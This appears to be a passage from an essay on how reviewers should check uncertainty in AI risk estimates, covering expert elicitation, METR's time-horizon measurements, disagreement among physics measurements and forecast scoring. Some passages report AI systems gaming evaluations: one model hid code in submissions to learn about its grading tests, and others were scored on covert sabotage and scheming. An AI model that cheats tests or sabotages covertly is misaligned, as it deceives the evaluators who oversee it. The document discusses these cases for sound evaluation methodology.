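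The simulation covers uncertainty about the average values of the inputs but leaves out random variation from year to year. A 5% chance that *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion is therefore not the same as a 5% chance of losing more than $1 billion next year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. For simplicity, they also assign zero probability to any route to success that the network doesn't include.

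The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks and breaks down both the increase in harm and the uncertainty by factor. The uncertainty breakdown is especially useful to a reviewer because it shows which inputs to vary first.

### Factors that move together

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model multiplies five inputs to estimate expected annual damage at $10 million. Each input's 95% range runs from a third of its best estimate to three times that estimate. If all five best estimates were three times too low, the product would be too low by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, they will tend to partly cancel out, because some estimates will be too high and others too low.

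Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, so the analyst can combine the errors in quadrature, as in an uncertainty budget. If $r$ is the correlation between any two errors and the logarithms follow a bell curve, the product is uncertain by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\ln 3\times\sqrt{5(1+4r)}\right)$$

| Correlation | Product uncertain by a factor of | 95% range | Average of the distribution |
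|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | $0.9 million to $117 million | $22 million |
| 0.1 | 18 | $0.5 million to $183 million | $30 million |
| 0.3 | 38 | $0.3 million to $380 million | $56 million |
| 0.5 | 70 | $0.1 million to $700 million | $106 million |
| 1 | 243 | $0.04 million to $2.4 billion | $508 million |

Every row uses the same five estimates from the experts. The range is much narrower in the first row than in the last only because the analyst assumed independence. That assumption also lowers the average from $508 million to $22 million, because the average depends heavily on the worst outcomes. Ignoring correlation therefore makes the risk look smaller as well as better understood.

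Murray and colleagues ask experts for the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying the probabilities is correct even if the steps are related. But the experts' errors can still be correlated, because an expert who overestimates how much AI helps with one step will probably overestimate it for the next. The simulation partly allows for this by drawing all the inputs for a run from a single expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together, but it doesn't allow for errors that all the experts share. Murray and colleagues also say that they don't model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

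Splitting a factor into smaller ones can also narrow the result. An expert might say the overall chance of success is uncertain by a factor of 30, but each of five steps is uncertain by a factor of 3. If the analyst treats the steps as independent, the uncertainty falls from a factor of 30 to a factor of 12, although nobody has learned anything. Murray and colleagues note that small steps are easier to estimate and to match with benchmarks, but experts may picture different attacks when they answer, and the combined estimates may then not describe any attack that could really happen.

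Nobody can measure the correlation between experts' errors exactly, but a reviewer can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn a claim. If the developer in the example claims 97.5% confidence that expected damage is below $500 million, the claim holds as long as the correlation is below about 0.38. It is much easier to argue about whether the correlation could plausibly be that high than to defend a single value for it.

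### Estimates from experts

People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

Risk models give experts many possible anchors, including the baseline estimate for each step. These anchors are relevant, but a wrong baseline may pull every later estimate towards it. Murray and colleagues ran a small check by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent a cybersecurity expert to review, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person. A stronger test would give different baselines to randomly chosen experts and measure how far their answers moved.

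Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and then revise them privately. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it can also lead the experts to agree on a mistake. If their ranges are more similar after the discussion, the reviewer should ask what the experts learned from each other.

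Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by their performance. The experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't, giving a median and a 90% range for each. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it. The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's record would be if the stated probabilities were right. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only four of ten answers scores close to zero, because a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts. The analyst multiplies this score by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges, and the product determines the expert's weight.

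Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the studies on a measure that combined calibration and narrowness. They produced narrower forecasts, with about twice as much information as those from equal weights, but calibration on the test questions was worse, so some of the extra narrowness was false precision.

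Murray and colleagues weight experts equally, so a reviewer could try weighting them by their performance on seed questions. Good seed questions for AI would be hard to find. An expert who predicts next year's benchmark scores well might know little about how criminals choose their targets. There is also no record of AI systems escaping human control.

They also tried using language models in place of human experts. They gave a model the profiles of five security specialists and averaged its answers. Estimates based on two similar benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, which shows that the model was consistent but not that it was right. The language model's estimates agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts, so a reviewer could learn something from running the risk model with each group's estimates separately.

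### More data in a wrong model

Collecting more data corrects a poor starting guess, but it can't correct a model whose possible answers are all wrong. Suppose that the data come from a distribution $p$, while the analyst's model allows only the distributions $q_\theta$. As data accumulate, the estimate normally settles on

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_p\left[\ln\frac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}\right]$$

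θ* is the value of θ that brings the model as close to the data as it can get. As observations accumulate, the calculated range shrinks around θ*, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, whether or not θ* is near the truth.

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of one-hour sessions and 40% of ten-hour sessions, because its mistakes build up. An analyst assumes that the failure rate per hour is constant, so the probability of failure within $t$ hours is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. With equal numbers of short and long sessions, the best-fitting value is λ = 0.046, which implies a 4.5% failure rate for one-hour sessions. After 100 sessions of each length, the typical 95% range for this rate is 3.2% to 5.9%. After 10,000 of each, it is 4.4% to 4.7%. Both ranges exclude the true 1%, because more data narrows the range without correcting the error caused by assuming a constant rate.

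Plotting the fit against the raw results would expose this mistake, since only 1% of the short sessions failed. A reviewer should always ask for this plot. The plot won't help with sessions longer than any tested, because different curves might fit the existing data equally well.

### Many analysts, one data set

The usual remedy is to list the modelling choices that could matter, give each a few defensible options, run every combination and report the spread of results. Four choices with three options each make 81 runs, which is feasible for most risk models. The spread shows how far the result depends on these choices. It is not a 95% interval, because nobody drew the options at random from a population that contains the right answer.

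Another way to find the spread is to give the same problem to independent teams. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly fewer red cards) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. A single team's interval would not have shown how much the teams disagreed.

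Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argued that much of this spread arose because the question was unclear and the teams interpreted it differently. If so, the teams were partly disagreeing about which quantity to estimate. Reviewers should sort out such differences before they count a spread as uncertainty about one number.

Safety engineers have run similar exercises. Around 1990, eleven European teams each assessed the risk from the same ammonia storage plant, and their estimates differed by orders of magnitude. About ten years later, seven teams assessed an ammonia storage facility in the ASSURANCE project. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) reported large differences in the teams' estimates of accident frequency and consequences. The teams that calculated probabilities nevertheless agreed well on which accidents ranked highest. A risk model can thus be a good guide to what to fix first,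 even if its estimate of total risk is unreliable. No one seems to have run a comparable exercise on a full AI risk model, although several teams could do so using the same benchmark scores and incident records.

### METR's time horizon

Analysts have tested METR's time horizon this way more thoroughly than most AI measurements. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR tests each model several times on 228 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%) to its success rate as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

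The intervals are now very wide for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the task set is saturated, meaning the model succeeds at so many of METR's longest tasks that the results barely show the task length at which its success rate drops below half. None of the tasks is longer than about 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. METR deserves credit for reporting wide intervals, since hiding the saturation would have made its estimates look more precise.

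METR had narrowed the intervals in January by adding tasks. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate (METR, 2026). This was real narrowing, because the model could have done better or worse on the new tasks. But only 5 of the 31 long tasks have measured human times, and the interval is calculated as if the estimated times for the other 26 were exact.

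In March, METR (2026) published a note on how its modelling choices affect its results. METR had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to about a fifth, and it used the note to look for other choices with similar effects. The table also includes *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later analysis of METR's data.

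| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other shapes of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 12 hours falls to 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for others |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 12 hours falls to 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |
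| Private tasks and the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |
| Failed human attempts included | 28–47% higher |

METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the published interval, and each change on its own does keep Opus 4.6's horizon there. When METR restricted the data to private tasks and corrected for errors in task lengths, four of the five curves it tried gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. METR gave no figure for the fifth because it sometimes failed to cross 50%. Two of the four horizons are just below the interval's lower end of 5 hours 18 minutes. This shows why a reviewer should try changes in combination, though it doesn't refute METR's conclusion, because the correction is rough and the smaller set of tasks would have a wider interval of its own.

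The choice of curve creates the problem described above, in which the estimate settles on the best value within a wrong statistical model. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. To account for these few failures, the fit makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR showed this by replacing every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

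*How to game the METR plot* gives an earlier example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every two-to-four-hour task. The post points out that such large conclusions rested on only 14 tasks.

The effect of private tasks on Opus 4.6 also came from a few tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time on four public machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. METR's interval allows for luck in which tasks were included by resampling groups of similar tasks, but resampling can't show how a model would do on tasks unlike any in the collection.

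That could matter much more than the shape of the curve. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures on AI's performance in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the real-work figures. The comparison has weaknesses, since it infers the METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index and the tasks people give AI at work are not a random sample. Even so, the gap is much larger than any METR found by changing the curve.

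The result can also depend on how evaluators detect and treat cheating. METR (2026) found in June that this heavily affected the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, of which 40 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops the runs with cheating. Its 50% horizon could therefore be below, above or exactly eight hours. Each option measures something different. Dropping the runs, for instance, assumes that without cheating the model would have succeeded on those tasks at the same rate as on the others.

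The trend is much less sensitive to these choices than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they double. But ErnestScribbler notes that if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time.

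Successive doublings of an AI's time horizon may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a flexible curve to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They still accept that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

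*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, includes robustness checks with its results. It also adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Longer tasks should reduce saturation, but the times people take to complete them are estimates, so adding these tasks may increase the uncertainty in another part of the measurement.

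### A delay of two or three days

Forecasters use METR's trend as an input to larger models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. In an update after the release of Opus 4.6, one of the group's forecasters lowered the 80% horizon that AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, citing how impressive Opus 4.6 was. If horizons double every four months, that judgement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

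Anthropic had announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In December 2026 the group estimated that this much smaller change would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

Estimating a delay to the day can make sense even when one parameter can move the date by six months. The delay is the difference between two runs of a model, and many errors affect both runs equally, as when evaluators test two AI systems on the same scenarios. The forecasters could be wrong by years about when dangerous capabilities will arrive and still be roughly right about the delay.

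Errors in the link between pretraining and dangerous capabilities don't cancel out. A result of 2.5 days means that only about 6% of a six-week delay carries through to dangerous capabilities. If a quarter did, the result would be more than ten days. The right fraction depends on how much progress comes from the smaller-scale research that Anthropic is continuing, whether another developer would reach the same capabilities first, and which capabilities count as dangerous. A reviewer should rerun the model with different assumptions about each.

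The "2 to 3 days" also describes the middle of the distribution, which readers could easily mistake for the full range. If there is a 70% chance that the postponement is 2 days and a 30% chance that it is 40, the median is 2 days but the average is more than 13. Anyone deciding whether the delay is worthwhile would need the average, or preferably the whole distribution. They would also need to know what Anthropic achieves with the time, since even a short delay could be valuable if the company used it to fix a serious security weakness.

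### Choosing the alternatives

An analyst who dislikes a result can make it look fragile by picking alternatives that change it. With enough freedom over priors, correlations and exclusions, almost any risk estimate can range from negligible to enormous. The spread then reflects the analyst's choices as much as the original interval did.

Testing each version on unseen data narrows the choice. METR left out one group of tasks at a time and measured how well each curve predicted the results on those tasks. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian used a similar test to show that their estimates improve on that curve. There is little reason to include a version in the spread if it predicts much worse than the others. This test can't distinguish between curves that agree on the existing tasks and differ only on longer ones, and it is little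 use for a model of catastrophes that have never happened.

When data can't settle which choice is best, the analyst can at least pick the alternatives before seeing their effects, and ask somebody who favours the original result to help draw up the list. The choice of alternatives can change the conclusion. Most of the changes in METR's note lower the 50% horizon, so someone who read only that note might conclude that the published figures are too high. But including failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, raises the figures.

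A developer is probably more tempted by the opposite abuse, which is to run hundreds of versions that differ only in unimportant ways and report that the result is robust. In METR's case, dropping the shortest tasks changes the horizons by less than 10%, and a check limited to choices like that would have missed everything in the table. A reviewer should therefore look at which assumptions stayed fixed in every run. If a risk model multiplies five factors and every run assumes their errors are independent, even hundreds of runs are little evidence that the result is robust.

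## Comparing claims with independent measurements and later events

The checks described so far all use material that the developer or analyst supplied, so they can't catch an error that nobody involved has thought of. People discover such errors when another team measures the same quantity and gets a different answer, or when later events contradict the estimate. Physicists have compared measurements this way for over two centuries, and their record shows how far to trust a stated margin of error.

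### Stated errors in physics

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986) examined past measurements of constants such as the speed of light and counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. If the reported uncertainties were accurate and the errors followed a bell curve, this should have happened 2% of the time. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that it happened between about 10% and 40% of the time.

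In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 ± 4 km/s for the speed of light. In 1941, after newer measurements, he recommended 299,776 ± 4. The true figure is about 299,792, which is inside the first range but differs from the second value by four times the stated error. The measurements of the late 1930s had agreed on a speed that was too low, so a reviewer in 1941 would have had little reason to object to the new value.

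Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, made the largest comparison of this kind, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey paired measurements of the same quantity and divided each pair's difference by its combined standard uncertainty.

| Measurements | Pairs differing by more than 2 | Pairs differing by more than 5 | Multiple that covers 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, for comparison | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |
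| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

Scientists usually double the standard error to get a 95% range, but for physical constants they would have had to multiply it by about seven. The laboratory comparisons are the newest data in the table and have the most extreme disagreements, so old or careless work doesn't explain the gap.

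Bailey's explanation is that researchers look for mistakes until their own checks agree about as well as the stated error predicts. This catches most large errors but misses many that are about as large as the stated error, and few of the checks are truly independent. Some very large mistakes also get through, as when one laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram and the true value was about 31.

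Six leading national laboratories agreed much better on physical standards such as length and mass, where they share methods and compare results regularly, than on chemical measurements, which had far more extreme disagreements. Even good agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because laboratories that share a method also share its biases. Bailey found that physics results published around the same time agree better than results published far apart, which suggests that common methods or expectations influence them.

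### Dark uncertainty and the Birge ratio

Thompson and Ellison (2011), in *Dark uncertainty*, compared the standard uncertainties that analysts had calculated using the GUM method with how much results from the same chemical methods actually varied. The calculated uncertainties were generally much too small. Chemists call the missing part "dark uncertainty", and it becomes visible only when somebody compares independent results.

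The Analytical Methods Committee (2012) gives two main reasons for dark uncertainty. Analysts overlook important sources of error, and they may be unconsciously selective about the information they use to assess their uncertainty. An AI evaluation team that wants to publish a clean result could plausibly do both.

The Birge ratio measures how much larger the spread between results is than their stated errors would lead one to expect. For $n$ results $x_i$ with standard uncertainties $u_i$,

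$$R_B=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{u_i}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average weighted by $1/u_i^2$. The ratio should be around 1 if the stated errors are right. If it is well above 1, the analyst can multiply the error of the average by it.

This leaves the weights unchanged, so the team with the smallest stated error still dominates the average, even if its error is small only because it overlooked something. The main alternative is to add the same extra variance to every result, which makes the weights more equal. This is usually safer when the analyst doesn't know which team underestimated its error.

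### The gravitational constant

The gravitational constant, G, is the best-known case of precise measurements that conflict. In *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019) examined sixteen modern measurements. The typical stated uncertainty was about 0.004%, but the standard deviation of the values was four times as large, and the Birge ratio was 3.6. Scaling up the stated uncertainties gave a consensus value of 6.67429 ± 0.00013 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²), while one method of adding an extra uncertainty term gave 6.67399 ± 0.00025. The two values differ by more than either uncertainty, and the second uncertainty is almost twice the first.

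The newest measurement of the gravitational constant added to the disagreement among earlier ones. A team at NIST under Stephan Schlamminger spent ten years repeating an experiment by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France. To avoid steering the result towards the French value, Schlamminger asked a colleague to subtract a secret number from some of the measured masses, and didn't learn that number until July 2024. The final value, published in April 2026, is 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², which is 0.0235% below the French one. The French team's stated standard uncertainty was about a tenth of that gap.

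Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, tested whether the new result fits the earlier ones, leaving out the French measurement because NIST used the same balance. If all the stated errors were right, a disagreement this large would have about a one in 80 million chance of occurring. Multiplying all the errors by 3, the factor that best fits the older results, makes the disagreement unremarkable. But if only the error of the old average is enlarged and NIST's errors are left as stated, the chance is still only about one in 4 million. The conclusion therefore depends on whether NIST underestimated its errors as badly as earlier teams did. NIST's four versions of the experiment disagree with each other by almost three times as much as their stated errors allow, which is some evidence that it did.

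Kumar also looked for a cause. NIST ran the balance in two modes, letting the gravitational pull twist it freely or holding it still with a voltage. The free mode gave a slightly larger twisting force in all four comparisons, and the gap was about the same size whether the masses were copper or much lighter sapphire. A constant offset fits this pattern much better than an error proportional to the force. If the offset is real, it should distort G more when physicists move the masses apart, which weakens the signal. They could test this prediction, which they could not have derived by multiplying the errors by 3.

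### Pooling two misbehaviour rates

Suppose, as an illustration, that two teams test the same agent and report misbehaviour rates of 2.0 ± 0.3% and 4.0 ± 0.4%, where the ± figures are standard errors. The weighted average is

$$\bar{x}=\frac{2.0/0.3^2+4.0/0.4^2}{1/0.3^2+1/0.4^2}=2.7\%$$

and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.3^2+1/0.4^2}}=0.24\text{ percentage points}$$

The pooled error is smaller than either team's, although the two results differ by four times their combined error, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 comparisons. The Birge ratio is

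$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{2.72-2.0}{0.3}\right)^2+\left(\frac{4.0-2.72}{0.4}\right)^2}=4$$

so the pooled error should be about 0.96 points. The additive method gives 3.0 ± 1.0%.

Even 0.96 is optimistic with only two teams, because two results give a very rough estimate of how much both underestimated their errors. If both teams underestimated them by the same unknown factor, the range 2.7 ± 0.96 will contain the true rate only half the time. Doubling the margin raises the coverage to about 70%. With only these two conflicting results, 95% coverage would require a margin almost 13 times as large, which is too wide to be useful.

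Widening the error bar makes sense when several results scatter without a pattern, the search for a cause has failed and someone still needs a figure. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, does this for moderate disagreements but may refuse to give an average when the disagreement is very large. A wider error bar would not have helped in 1996, when Germany's national measurement institute reported a value of the gravitational constant, G, 50 standard errors from the accepted one. Bailey recounts that it took eight years to find the cause, a wrong assumption about part of the apparatus.

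AI evaluators can look for the cause of a discrepancy much more easily than physicists can, because they can exchange transcripts. In the illustration, each team's judge could grade the other team's runs. If the first team's judge flags about 2% of the second team's runs, the gap comes from the grading. If it flags about 4%, the scenarios or the scaffold are more likely to be the cause. The teams might then discover that only the second team counts misleading summaries as misbehaviour. In that case they shouldn't pool their results, because the pooled figure of 2.7% wouldn't measure misbehaviour under either definition.

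### When evaluators test the same AI models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off, and published the results together in August. Each company could compare the same six models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. In OpenAI's scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour. So o3 did comparatively well in both companies' tests. The tests measured different quantities, so they can't be used to calculate a Birge ratio, and OpenAI warned that each company's greater familiarity with its own models made exact comparisons difficult.

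The exercise also showed how much a ranking can depend on the scoring. On OpenAI's factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. In an invented example, one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 30 wrong. The first has a lower error rate per question (5% against 30%), but the second gives more correct answers (60 against 25), so a developer could truthfully claim that either model is better.

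In Anthropic's sabotage tests, the Claude models succeeded at covert sabotage more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic thought this was largely because the Claude models were better at the underlying tasks. Relative to its general ability, o4-mini was quite effective at sabotage. The raw success rate is more relevant to the harm a model could do today, while adjusting for general ability gives a better measure of its skill at sabotage in particular.

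Governments have tried a more controlled comparison. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran its first joint test in late 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The institutes found that small differences in method and techniques for running a model more cheaply can change the results. A second exercise compared AI judges with human graders in ten languages and found that disagreements between them varied by language and type of harm. In July 2025, a third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattack skills and leaks of sensitive information.

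These exercises are closer to a laboratory comparison than the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was, because the institutes tried to hold the model and the task fixed. So far they have mainly produced a list of settings that evaluators need to agree on. Several institutes could estimate dark uncertainty by independently measuring the same misbehaviour rate, each with its own stated error, and only then comparing results. If they first agree on every detail of the method, their results will match more closely, but any bias in the method will affect them all.

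### The Space Shuttle and the reactor study

Events can test an estimate more severely than a second measurement can, because nobody chooses how the test is done. NASA's official estimate for the Space Shuttle was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, according to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. *Challenger* exploded in 1986, on the programme's 25th mission. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100.

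The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000 at the official rate and 22% at the engineers' rate. The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, with a 95% Wilson interval from 1 in 240 to 1 in 19. The engineers' rate is within this range, but it may still have been too optimistic for the early years, since a later NASA reconstruction put the risk of the first flights at about 1 in 10.

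A reviewer could have rejected the official figure before the accident. Feynman pointed out that it implied launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and losing only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Shuttle engineers could claim to be more careful, but management had no evidence that could support an improvement by a factor of 4,000.

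The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, traced how combinations of equipment failures and human mistakes could lead to an accident, and estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. The group couldn't say whether the central estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission accepted the group's criticism, which was about false precision.

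Two months later, part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted. By then, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 430 reactor-years since 1969, so the study's central estimate implied about a 2% chance of such an accident. The accident is evidence against the estimate but doesn't refute it. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of a pandemic that would surprise an expert who had given it a 10% chance, though the forecast could still have been sound. The study had also drawn attention to small leaks and operator error, both of which contributed to the accident. Like the teams that assessed the ammonia plants, its analysts were better at identifying what could go wrong than at estimating how often it would.

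### Scoring forecasts

A single surprise is hard to interpret, but a long series of forecasts can be scored. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score is

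$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. The logarithmic score, $-\ln p$ where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper.

The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters for rare events. Over the Shuttle's 135 flights, the average Brier scores would be nearly the same, at 0.0148 for the official estimate and 0.0146 for the engineers'. The total logarithmic scores would be 23.0 and 10.5, which means the flight record was about 260,000 times as probable under the engineers' estimate. A developer whose risk forecasts are all close to zero should therefore use a logarithmic score and be suspicious of a good Brier score.

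One proper rule for scoring a 95% range adds its width to 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, so lower scores are better. In an invented example, one forecaster says a failure rate is between 1.4% and 2.6%, and another says it is between 1% and 5%. If the true rate is 2.2%, the first scores 1.2 and the second scores 4. If it is 3%, the first scores 17.2 and the second still scores 4. Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery (2007) recommend preferring narrower forecasts only among forecasters who are calibrated. Judging forecasts by narrowness alone would make the most overconfident forecaster look best.

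Forecasts can improve while their ranges stay just as unreliable. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe almost 400 US government projections of energy demand in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections were generally closer to the truth and had narrower ranges, but the errors were just as large relative to the ranges as before. The forecasters had learned something about energy demand and apparently nothing about their own overconfidence. (The government didn't state a probability for its ranges, so the analysts assumed 68%.)

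Forecasts about AI have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey were mostly good. The forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and reached a harsher conclusion. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on general questions) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

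The two results cover different questions and periods, so they don't contradict each other, but they show why one good year is weak evidence of calibration. Forecasts about AI benchmarks and revenue tend to be right or wrong together, because faster progress than expected affects all of them. Twenty such forecasts may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Both comparisons also mostly concern central estimates. To check coverage, a reviewer would need the forecasters' ranges and the number of outcomes that fell outside them. The superforecasters' poor results are a reason not to assume that a good record on elections or economics carries over to AI.

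### Predictions registered in advance

A forecast is only worth scoring if the forecaster couldn't change it after seeing the result. Registering a forecast means publishing it, or giving a dated copy to someone independent, before the result exists. The entry should state the quantity being predicted, a range, the probability that the quantity falls within that range, and the rule for deciding what happened.

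An AI developer could register a 95% range for the misbehaviour rate that an outside evaluator will find in its next model. Over twenty independent predictions, a calibrated developer would expect one result to fall outside its range and would have less than a 2% chance of four or more such misses. A developer whose true miss rate was 22%, the rate at which pairs of measurements of physical constants disagree in Bailey's table, would have about a two-thirds chance of four or more. Twenty predictions are enough to expose gross overconfidence much of the time, but too few to distinguish a 95% range from a 90% one.

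AI evaluators can blind their tests much as NIST did with its sealed envelope. They can mix transcripts from the old and new models, remove the labels, and fix the grading instructions and exclusions before anybody learns which model produced which run. This stops them from changing the rules in the new model's favor, but it can't remove an error already in the method, as the measurement of G showed.

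### Catastrophes have no track record

These methods all need outcomes, and nobody can collect a series of AI catastrophes. A catastrophe would provide evidence about the risk, but too late to be useful. A year without one is likely whether the annual risk is 1% or 0.001%, so it barely helps us choose between those estimates.

People who assess AI risks lack the feedback that makes forecasters good. Weather forecasters, who are well calibrated, predict many similar events and soon learn the outcomes. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident despite strong incentives to be accurate. AI risk assessors are in a situation closer to that of these officials than to that of weather forecasters.

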